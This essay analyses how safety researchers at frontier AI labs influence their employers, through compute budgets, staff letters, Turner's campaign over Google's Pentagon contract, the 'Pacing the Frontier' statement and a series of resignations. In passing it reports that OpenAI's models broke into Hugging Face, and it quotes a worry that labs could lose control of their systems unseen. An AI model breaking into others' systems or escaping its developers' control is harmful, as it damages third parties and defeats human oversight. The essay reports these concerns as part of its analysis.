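Leaving a frontier lab is expensive for employees with unvested equity. That keeps critics at the lab, but it also gives managers a reason to doubt that those critics will leave.

### Why compute is easier to win than time

leogao, the OpenAI researcher, argues that safety staff can win a good deal if they ask for the right things. People who build more capable models hate it when a safety review moves their release date. They mind much less if a safety team takes 5% of the company's compute, and less still if the team does good work somewhere out of their way.

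According to this argument, the reason is that a lab has less serial time to spare than resources, serial time being time when one step has to wait for another to finish. A lab can buy more chips and run them in parallel, but it cannot recover a lost month.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's rate of progress grows with its compute raised to the power 0.4, so that doubling its chips makes it about 32% faster. If the lab gives 5% of its compute to alignment research, its progress slows by about 2% (0.95^0.4 ≈ 0.98), and a year's work takes roughly a week longer. A review process that slowed every step by 5% would add about 19 days. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, and 5% of that would have been about $370 million, a very large budget for alignment research.

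Small delays matter because the labs are so close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing a six-week delay as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A critic replied that if safety staff never slow a release, the company is spending a small part of its budget to protect its main research from bad publicity, not really trading with them. The critic added that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team when the team had a claim on enough compute to affect releases.

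leogao answered that a good trade is one in which each side gives up something that costs it little and helps the other side a lot. The teams building more capable models lose some compute and money for salaries, and grumble. The alignment teams hire excellent people and do a great deal of research, and the company gets some good publicity. If OpenAI solved interpretability, the problem of reading what goes on inside a model, the world would gain far more than it lost by thinking slightly better of OpenAI. A company that only wanted publicity would also spend its money differently, leogao points out, for instance on using AI to cure cancer in puppies. And employees don't have to praise their company in public or say anything they think untrue.

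leogao attaches a condition, which is that the research must be good. Useless work is a waste whoever pays for it.

The argument that safety staff can change a lab from inside is convincing for research that the lab can use without delaying anything, such as a cheaper way to monitor a model. It is less convincing when the research shows that a model is dangerous and nobody knows how to fix it. That finding helps only if the lab agrees to a delay, and a safety team that has never asked for one cannot know whether the lab would agree.

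Safety teams have not always found compute easy to get. The compute OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, if spread evenly, came to about the same share each year as in leogao's example, but the team reportedly got far less. leogao blames the shortfall on the crisis over Altman's dismissal, and thinks that even on purely selfish grounds OpenAI would have done better to keep the promise or make a smaller one, because breaking it brought so much bad publicity. leogao may be right, but that would mean a safety team's compute can depend on the outcome of a boardroom dispute.

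### The staff letter that brought Altman back

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees showed how much power a workforce can have. The board dismissed Altman on Friday the 17th, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday evening more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the directors. They wrote that they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless the whole board stepped down and reinstated him and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too.

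The signatories risked little. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI, and its chief technology officer said it would match their pay. They seemed to have more to lose by doing nothing. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier in the year. Someone hoping to sell $2 million of shares might have got about $670,000 at the old price, or nothing if the company fell apart.

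Employees had motives besides money. Many admired Altman, and the board had barely explained itself. According to the letter, the directors had also told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This must have sounded reckless to employees who believed in that mission and had spent years on it.

The staff's threat to leave worked within days, but it helped the founder against the board that was supposed to restrain him. The staff had one simple demand, which Microsoft and the other investors shared, and they had somewhere to go. Safety staff who wanted to stop a profitable release would have none of those advantages. Even if a rival lab offered them jobs, it might be about to release something similar.

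A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use if the staff will leave with that person.

### Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind had unusually clear promises to appeal to. When the founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology, according to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. In 2018 DeepMind publicly pledged not to help anyone build, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean also signed the pledge as individuals. That year Google published AI Principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

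Google removed both prohibitions on 4 February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the revision. He later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that a more dangerous world had made it necessary to work with governments. Turner replies that this contradicts Hassabis's own announcement of the changes. The 2018 text listed things Google would not do, whatever the benefits. After the revision, Google could weigh each case separately, and staff no longer had a rule to hold it to.

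Turner's campaign began after federal agents killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in January 2026. He learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and started asking the company to stop. He was already doing this when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and Turner set out to get Google to refuse too.

| When (2026) | Whom he approached | What he wanted | What happened |
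|---|---|---|---|
| February | Hassabis, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and the head of Google Cloud | An end to work for the immigration agencies | None of them replied |
| Late February | Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher, and the safety association he helps to lead | A public statement backing Anthropic's right to refuse | The association promised a poll of its members and never held it |
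| Late February | Dean, through a petition with about 250 signatures | Help in stopping any deal without limits on weapons and surveillance | Dean did not stop the deal, but in March he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic |
| 17 March | Dean, over lunch | That he lead a new body to review military contracts | Dean did not take up the idea |
| 1 April | Hassabis | That he consider a 25-page proposal | Hassabis sent it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment |
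| Late April | Pichai, through a letter from more than 600 employees | A refusal of classified work | Google signed the contract |

The 25-page proposal was a counter-offer that Google could have put to the Pentagon. It set two main limits. Google's AI would not go into systems that selected and attacked targets without appropriate human control over each attack. The government also would not use it to turn bulk data into intelligence about individuals who were not already under investigation. Missile defence and logistics would still be allowed. Seven senior employees would form a body to advise on contracts. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to Google's AI staff would record when they had done so.

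Turner tried to make his proposal easy to accept. It gave Google Cloud, which sells to the Pentagon, two of the seven seats and limited any delay to ten days. He says experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal. More junior policy staff also seemed keen, but told him an answer would take months.

Turner also considered whose threat to resign might work. If several senior people threatened to leave together, he reasoned, Google could offer some of them large bonuses to stay, and the rest would lose confidence. Suppose the plan needs five people and each has an 80% chance of holding firm. The chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If the plan needs only one person, the chance is 80%, provided that person matters enough. So Turner put most of his hopes on Dean.

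The campaign had an effect for a time. By mid-March some Pentagon officials doubted whether they could rely on Google, partly because Dean and other Google researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic. They remembered that Google had dropped a military contract in 2018 after its employees protested. Meanwhile senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would never agree to "all lawful use", and he wrote them a memo explaining why he thought it would.

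Google signed the deal in late April. The reported terms allow "any lawful government purpose". They state that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but they give Google no veto over lawful government decisions. They also require Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 pm, because Google never announced the deal internally. He left on 9 June without another job.

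Google's management defended the arrangement as a "responsible approach to supporting national security" and stressed that the Pentagon was getting commercial models on standard industry terms. Turner doubts that this protects anyone. He guesses that the models run on isolated government servers, where Google cannot see what the military does with them.

Turner, who blogs as turntrout, blames Dean for not threatening to leave, writing that Dean "could have stopped the deal but didn't". His main evidence is that the contract has no binding limits. He thinks it would have had them if Dean had made the threat, but nobody knows whether the threat would have worked. Google was also worried about how the government might treat it. Dean may have argued hard in private and lost. Turner chose not to describe their private conversations, so outsiders cannot tell whether Dean did.

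Dean left Google in August 2026 to found a start-up with colleagues. He said they wanted the fun and freedom of doing so, and that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them. No public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon contract. Turner accepts this, though he was glad Dean was now keeping to the 2018 pledge.

Hassabis has instead defended seeking influence through trust. He told his biographer that he first wanted safety guarantees from Google that did not rely on trust, then decided to build trust with its leaders so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up. Turner asks what this achieved if it could not produce a single binding clause in so clear a case. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but the terms were already close to the weakest that Turner could imagine.

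Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to resist the Pentagon's demands, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Neither company held out, but Anthropic, whose leaders wanted the limits themselves, did. The comparison suggests that employees' convictions have much more effect when their leaders already share them.

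### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, three months after Google signed, staff from rival labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi prints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that models could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research.

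Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause later, with an outside party checking that every company complied, but did not want one yet (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, which made the danger easier to picture.

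About 1,200 people signed within a day or so, and Willison (2026) gives a count of 1,324 from early August. The signers included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Zvi quotes an early tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind.

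Almost a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the list from the first day, when it had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Some may just have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. But people who hesitate to sign a mild statement that several of the industry's leaders have signed will probably hesitate more to sign one that their own chief executive opposes.

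Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement's wording was far too weak. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is a few per cent or over 90%, yet the signatories had said only that a good outcome was "not guaranteed". Zvi agreed that the statement understated the danger but defended the wording because fewer people would have signed a stronger version.

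OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios reported, so the statement is hard to count as a victory for staff over their employers. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the statement, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause, so the statement cannot have prompted that position.

The statement does fit leogao's argument about delay. If labs resist slowing down mainly because their rivals would overtake them, each would lose much less in a slowdown that covered everybody. leogao signed as Leo Gao and wrote that to survive, the world must coordinate to slow the race. The labs may not be free to arrange this themselves, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised this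 problem in June. It gave the signatories a good reason to appeal to the government.

Policy researchers took up the request quickly. On 5 August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out tentative proposals for American rules, developed over most of a week. Fist, Khan and colleagues were less sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but thought some preparation was worthwhile either way. Their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* included better technology for verifying agreements between parties that don't trust each other. In September, the sponsors of several state AI laws called for coordinated pacing in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

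The signatories had addressed their request to the federal government, which by October had come close to refusing it. On 29 September technology leaders had lunch at the White House and signed a "constitution" under which they would police themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI*. President Trump dismissed concerns about AI as a hoax and praised the companies' "tremendous self-regulation".

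Some of the most senior signatories did begin work on the tools. In November Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its makers train it for particular jobs. In December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who had also signed in July, published Anthropic's own figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

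Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had forced the decision, according to the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces. Labs are supposed to resist delays more than anything else. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products on schedule. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Nothing public shows whether safety staff pushed for the delay or the founders decided on it themselves.

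### Which requests have succeeded

Employees have won most easily when they asked for something their leaders already wanted or could grant with little sacrifice. OpenAI's staff got Altman back with the help of the company's largest investor. Two labs endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" because it required nothing of them that year. If leogao is right, requests for a research budget are also easy to win, at least until the research gives someone a reason to stop a launch.

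Staff have also persuaded companies to turn down work, usually when the contract was small or the company could find other customers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and wrote its AI Principles. Later that year it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the new principles and partly because it lacked some of the necessary certifications. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for drone swarms, though it officially cited a lack of resources.

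A researcher who wants a company to turn something down has a better chance with a specific project, early on, before a powerful customer has made refusal dangerous. Google faced the drone contest and the classified contract within three months of each other. In the contest, reviewers could see that Google's AI would go into weapons, and the company could leave quietly. The classified contract covered any lawful purpose, so there was no particular use to object to, and Google had just seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing similar terms.

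There is no public case of safety staff forcing a frontier lab to give up a major customer or delay an important model against its leaders' wishes. Such cases might stay secret, since a lab that gave way would have little reason to publicize it. Leaders supported the publicly known delays, at OpenAI in September 2026 and at Anthropic two months later. Safety staff may have influenced those decisions by supplying the evidence that persuaded the leaders, but outsiders rarely see this kind of influence.

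Companies can also reverse the changes staff win. The staff's clearest success, the weapons clause in Google's AI Principles, lasted less than seven years. Google's leaders could delete it without asking the employees whose protest had led to it, and they did so a year before the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use.

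## What resignations show and what they leave out

Safety staff who lose an argument inside a lab can leave, as Alex Turner did after Google signed its Pentagon contract. Some publish letters or essays explaining why, and these are now the best-known evidence of how people with strong values fare at frontier labs. A resignation can be strong evidence about the person who left without showing much about the company or the colleagues who stayed.

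### Departures from 2024 to October 2026

| Date | Who left | Job | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, OpenAI | No specific safety complaint |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Co-lead of Superalignment, OpenAI | Products came before safety |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness, OpenAI | More independence and freedom to publish |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | Personal integrity, a world in crisis, a wish to write |
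| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | Researcher, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| March 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski | Robotics, OpenAI | The company's deal with the Pentagon |
| August 2026 | Joe Benton | Safety researcher, Anthropic | Competition makes every lab neglect safety |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | A reckless race to superintelligence |
| About 1 October 2026 | David Robinson | Lead writer of safety reports, OpenAI | A careless culture |

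OpenAI closed teams as their leaders left. It ended Superalignment in May 2024. In October, when Brundage resigned, it closed AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web. These closures are better evidence about OpenAI than the resignations are, because the company chose them. However, members of a closed team can continue similar work elsewhere in the company.

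Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI earlier in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he suspected others who had left shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and unready for the consequences, but that he could not speak for all of them. Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) notes that Sutskever never publicly attributed his departure to a particular dispute over safety. He soon founded a company that aims to build safe superintelligence, though, at first without the distraction of commercial products.

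Sharma's last day at Anthropic was 9 February 2026, the day Hitzig left OpenAI. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported the two exits together, as a sign that commercial pressure might be outweighing safety. Their reasons had little in common. Hitzig objected specifically to the introduction of ads in ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she feared that a company holding so many people's confessions about their health and relationships would have a reason to influence those people in ways nobody could detect, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself.

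Sharma's letter, which he published in full under the name mrinank in *Why I Left Anthropic*, became famous for the sentence "The world is in peril." In the next sentence, he wrote that the danger comes "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from several connected crises. He praised his colleagues and wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic and hoped to study poetry. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the company, where staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

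Sharma's last remark bears directly on whether people can keep their values inside a lab, and he was senior enough to know. But he gave no example, and confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing the two internal documents in which he set out his concerns. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether he meant a weakened safeguard or the ordinary pressure of deadlines.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

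Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, so he is not an example of a safety researcher who lost faith in safety work. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

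On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly as they would (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

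He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but admit in private that they are afraid. He considered it arrogant for a private company to decide that the race was unavoidable and enter its final stage. He was hopeful about an agreement between American labs because the attack on Hugging Face had made one easier to imagine. He was less hopeful about stopping a global race, which might take something as costly as a temporary ban on improving models, according to the translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

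Coxon's complaint was that Anthropic's safety work was no match for the pressure around it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he did not call the work a sham, though many readers thought he had. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop* the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He added that there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing on.

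The interview and the resignation post are consistent if Coxon thinks racing towards self-improving AI is irresponsible however carefully a company takes each step. But in that case he is criticising Anthropic's strategy and predicting its behaviour, not reporting that it broke a promise.

That he saw no corner-cutting is also weak evidence that there was none. Suppose a new pretraining researcher had a 30% chance of noticing if Anthropic had cut corners that summer. He would then have been 70% likely to see nothing if the company had cut corners, and certain to see nothing if it had not. Someone who initially thought corner-cutting was 50% likely should lower that estimate to about 41%.

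Coxon is a much better witness to his own motives. Anthropic employees' shares begin to vest after six months, and he left after four, so he kept none. If his grant vested evenly over four years, two more months would have secured an eighth of it. His timing is hard to explain as a career move or an early retirement. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing the company of recklessness is unlikely to raise their price.

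His account of how his feelings changed also helps explain the timing. At first the job felt to him like any other mathematical research, and he left the philosophy and strategy to other people. By the end he thought he might be truly afraid of the models he would train next, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left frontier labs.

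### Colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied on X the following day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and about what people at Anthropic believe, but he did not agree that the company was irresponsible, and he stayed. Both men were afraid, so their disagreement seems to be about whether a frightened person does more good by helping a lab that is trying to act responsibly or by refusing to take part, and a resignation cannot settle that question.

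Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also supported part of Coxon's account, writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that more senior people are more concerned, and that companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors. He said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

Marks's reply partly supports both sides of the dispute. Marks, a current employee, named commercial pressure as a reason the labs continue, as the commercial-incentive account holds. But shortly before a stock market listing that would make much of the staff rich, he and Hubinger also said under their own names that their employer's technology might cause human extinction. People who had quietly adopted the company's interests as their own would be unlikely to do that. Still, Anthropic has always talked about catastrophe,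 so its employees risk less by discussing it than by accusing the company of breaking a specific promise.

### Two departures from safety work

Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon resigned, but his departure drew much less attention. He was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. "This is not about one particular company," he added. Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack, but he thought this was partly luck.

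Benton described many safety researchers as people who want to do right but feel trapped between taking part in enormous harm and making way for someone worse. He chose to work on making the labs more visible to outsiders. He argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever learning of it, and he doubted that governments would restrain activity they could not see.

Robinson's complaint was closer to the daily work of a lab. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that in three and a half years at OpenAI he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he criticised the company's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He wanted precautions more like those in nuclear power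 and aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of attitude, but found it nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the week Robinson resigned. But a company can stop one bad model and still hurry its staff through other launches, and Robinson, who oversaw 12 sets of safety reports, would have seen that hurry first-hand.

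Robinson called his announcement "something of a cliché" and himself part of a "parade of former colleagues", quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He also wrote that he agreed with others who had recently left. Benton had planned to write about his move eventually, but did so that week because of Coxon. Similar criticisms from several former employees within a month are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the critics had never heard each other's views.

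### Why public departures are a poor sample

Even a lab whose staff were all content would lose people. Two-year retention is 80% at Anthropic and 67% at OpenAI (SignalFire, 2025). If people leave at a steady rate, about 11% of Anthropic's staff and 18% of OpenAI's leave each year. At that rate, a safety team of 25 at OpenAI could expect to lose four or five people a year without any disagreement over safety.

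Staff growth makes the number of resignations even harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that research and engineering staff had grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI since 2022, and by 152% at Anthropic. At OpenAI's growth rate, the number of people leaving would almost quadruple in two years even if the share who quit stayed the same, so more resignations in 2026 than in 2024 need not mean that discontent has spread.

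SignalFire's figures cover all staff, and no published retention figure appears to compare safety staff with everyone else. The closest is Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to about 16 within months in 2024. At the company's ordinary rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year. If he was right, these staff left more than twice as fast as their colleagues. But his estimate is one former employee's count of a small group, in the year when OpenAI closed two of its teams, so it isn't evidence about safety staff at other labs or in calmer years.

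People also leave for reasons that have nothing to do with principle. Of the researchers who left Google DeepMind over the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*. At least 60% therefore joined a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost its head of ethics, head of safety systems, chief futurist and a former leader of AI safety teams in the summer of 2026. Commercial executives were leaving at the same time, so these departures may be less alarming than they look.

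Sometimes the lab and the departing employee dispute the reason for the departure. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. According to KFGO, the company said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell whether she was dismissed over safety.

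People who publicly explain why they left are not typical even of those who leave. Suppose 20 safety staff leave in a year, five over safety and 15 for other reasons. If 60% of the first group and 5% of the second publish an explanation, there would be, on average, three statements about safety and fewer than one about anything else. Safety would then account for about 80% of the published explanations but only a quarter of the departures.

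For years, legal terms distorted the record in the opposite direction. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. After journalists exposed these terms in May 2024, Altman apologised and OpenAI began releasing former staff from them. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Anthropic had used similar agreements with some departing employees. The silence of people who left in those years therefore doesn't show that they were satisfied, and Sharma's case shows that confidentiality rules can still keep the most useful details private.

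Employees who stay sometimes speak publicly. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from other firms signed a public letter that called the leading AI companies untrustworthy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now*. More than two years later, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt from within their companies. But most employees have never said publicly what they think of their lab's conduct.

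The publicity a resignation gets is no guide to the quality of the testimony. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered, because public opinion had turned against data centres in the meantime, and notes that a claim can seem more plausible just because people keep repeating it. Leike's post had far fewer views than Coxon's, but he knew far more about a particular broken promise because he had run the team whose computing power OpenAI withheld.

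### What a departure is evidence of

Giving up a lot of money to leave is good evidence that a person's values have survived the job. Coxon gave up shares he could have had in two months, and Kokotajlo risked losing a fortune he had already earned. Resigning is weaker evidence for someone with several years of vested shares, who can usually afford to leave. A resignation also doesn't show whether leaving was the wiser choice, or whether others should follow, as Yoshua Bengio urged them to in October 2026.

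The eight people New York Magazine interviewed had all known about the risks when they joined, and some had joined because of them. In 不懂经's reading, they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. If so, their aims held steady while their opinion of their employers fell, which is the opposite of value drift. But a journalist looking for people who resigned over their employer's conduct will seldom meet anyone whose principles faded, since such people have less reason to resign.

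A resignation is most useful as evidence about a company when the person leaving describes something specific that they were in a position to see. Leike's complaint about OpenAI meets that standard, and other sources confirmed much of it. Robinson could observe the pace of launches directly, though "culture" is hard for an outsider to check. Benton worked on safety at Anthropic, the lab with the best reputation for it, and still concluded that competition determined how much care the labs took. His testimony therefore supports the commercial-incentive account of the whole industry, but it gives little reason to think worse of Anthropic than of its rivals.

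Resignations are weakest as evidence about the people who stay. Suppose that in any year 85% of employees with intact safety values stay, compared with 92% of those whose values have faded. Each additional year at the lab then multiplies the odds that someone's values have faded by only 0.92/0.85, or about 1.08, and five years by about 1.5. An observer who took staying as a sign that someone had given up their safety values would misjudge Hubinger, who, Benton notes, had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich.

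When a critic leaves, the remaining staff are less critical on average and have less experience to draw on. But it is still hard to predict what they can do. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in the summer of 2026. By late September Saachi Jain held that post, and she explained why the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

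## Whether to join, and on what terms

A researcher deciding whether to accept an offer from a frontier lab has to estimate what their own work there would change, and ask whether they would notice later if the estimate was wrong. They can't settle the decision by counting resignations. People who fear the same catastrophe have argued in public for years about whether to join, often answering each other directly.

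### The case against joining

Joe Rogero wrote in a June 2025 essay that several software engineers had asked whether they should work at a frontier lab, and that the answer was always no. Rogero argues that labs mainly produce research that makes models more capable, and that none is on track to solve the hard parts of alignment. In Rogero's view, applicants who plan to do only safety research misjudge the problem. The lab probably won't force them to switch to capabilities work, but most of the safety work it supports will either improve the next model or help to excuse building it.

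Rogero's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This alignment technique also made chatbots good enough to sell. Even a test for dangerous abilities can serve both safety and commercial purposes, because a team with a good measure of some skill can train a model to score higher on it.

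Rogero also doubts that one more researcher would shift the odds. To steer a lab from inside, a person would have to win an influential position, keep their own views while doing so, push the company against its financial interest and survive the backlash. If each step had an even chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be about 6%.

The best reply came from a commenter who asked how anyone would align the leading labs' models if those labs had no alignment researchers. A technique invented at a nonprofit protects nobody until someone inside a lab builds it into a system. Rogero answered that ordinary engineers could probably apply a reliable published method, and that Anthropic could not hold off for long if researchers advised against training the next model. But no such method exists yet, and adapting half-finished methods to new models takes people who understand those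 methods. Rogero's point about delay is stronger. Anthropic's November 2026 postponement lasted at least six weeks, which falls short of stopping until the problem is solved.

In an earlier essay, Remmelt Ellen argues that labs use their alignment work to look responsible, which helps them avoid stricter rules and recruit more idealistic engineers. Ellen would rather the labs admitted to being reckless than filled safety posts that were close to ceremonial. Ellen had complained to 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on using their careers to do good, because its job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, including some in product and IT support. Nine months after the complaint, the charity had removed one of the listings.

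Someone replied that even a ceremonial post has uses. Someone in it can see what is going on, record concerns in writing, and talk over lunch with colleagues who might otherwise never meet anyone worried about safety. They will also be in place if the company's politics change. Ellen answered that this depends on whether insiders ever expose bad practice, and asked when they would do it if not now. Rogero doubts that a newcomer could expose it. Labs are likely to keep the most alarming information among senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets one chance, and there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders.

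In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio (2026) made a more personal appeal in an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work on deep learning. He writes that for years he believed what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved, telling himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would fix them in time. After ChatGPT was released, he could no longer believe this. He grants that there are "real reasons to continue" at a lab, above all access to its information and resources. But he thinks safety work there is not slowing the race enough, and he asks people who truly put safety first to leave.

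He also offers them an alternative in LawZero (2025), the nonprofit he launched in Montreal to develop AI that is safe by design, without commercial pressure. According to the letter, Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but it and similar groups lack time and people. Bengio is therefore recruiting as well as warning, though his confession is still useful evidence. He was a university professor during the years he describes, so a researcher can reason this way without a lab's salary or shares, and may keep doing so after leaving a lab.

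Bengio's appeal may draw away only the people who take safety most seriously. If they leave and everyone else stays, the labs will race at nearly the same speed with fewer staff inclined to object. The alternatives also can't match a lab's resources. The $200 million is less than 3% of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. The appeal would do more if it persuaded the people who make models more capable, and he did address them too.

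### Access, influence and the 20.01% argument

The usual reason for joining is access. 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) lists stronger models, more compute, more information and better collaborators. Someone who writes a lab's safety procedures can also talk every day to the people who will have to follow them.

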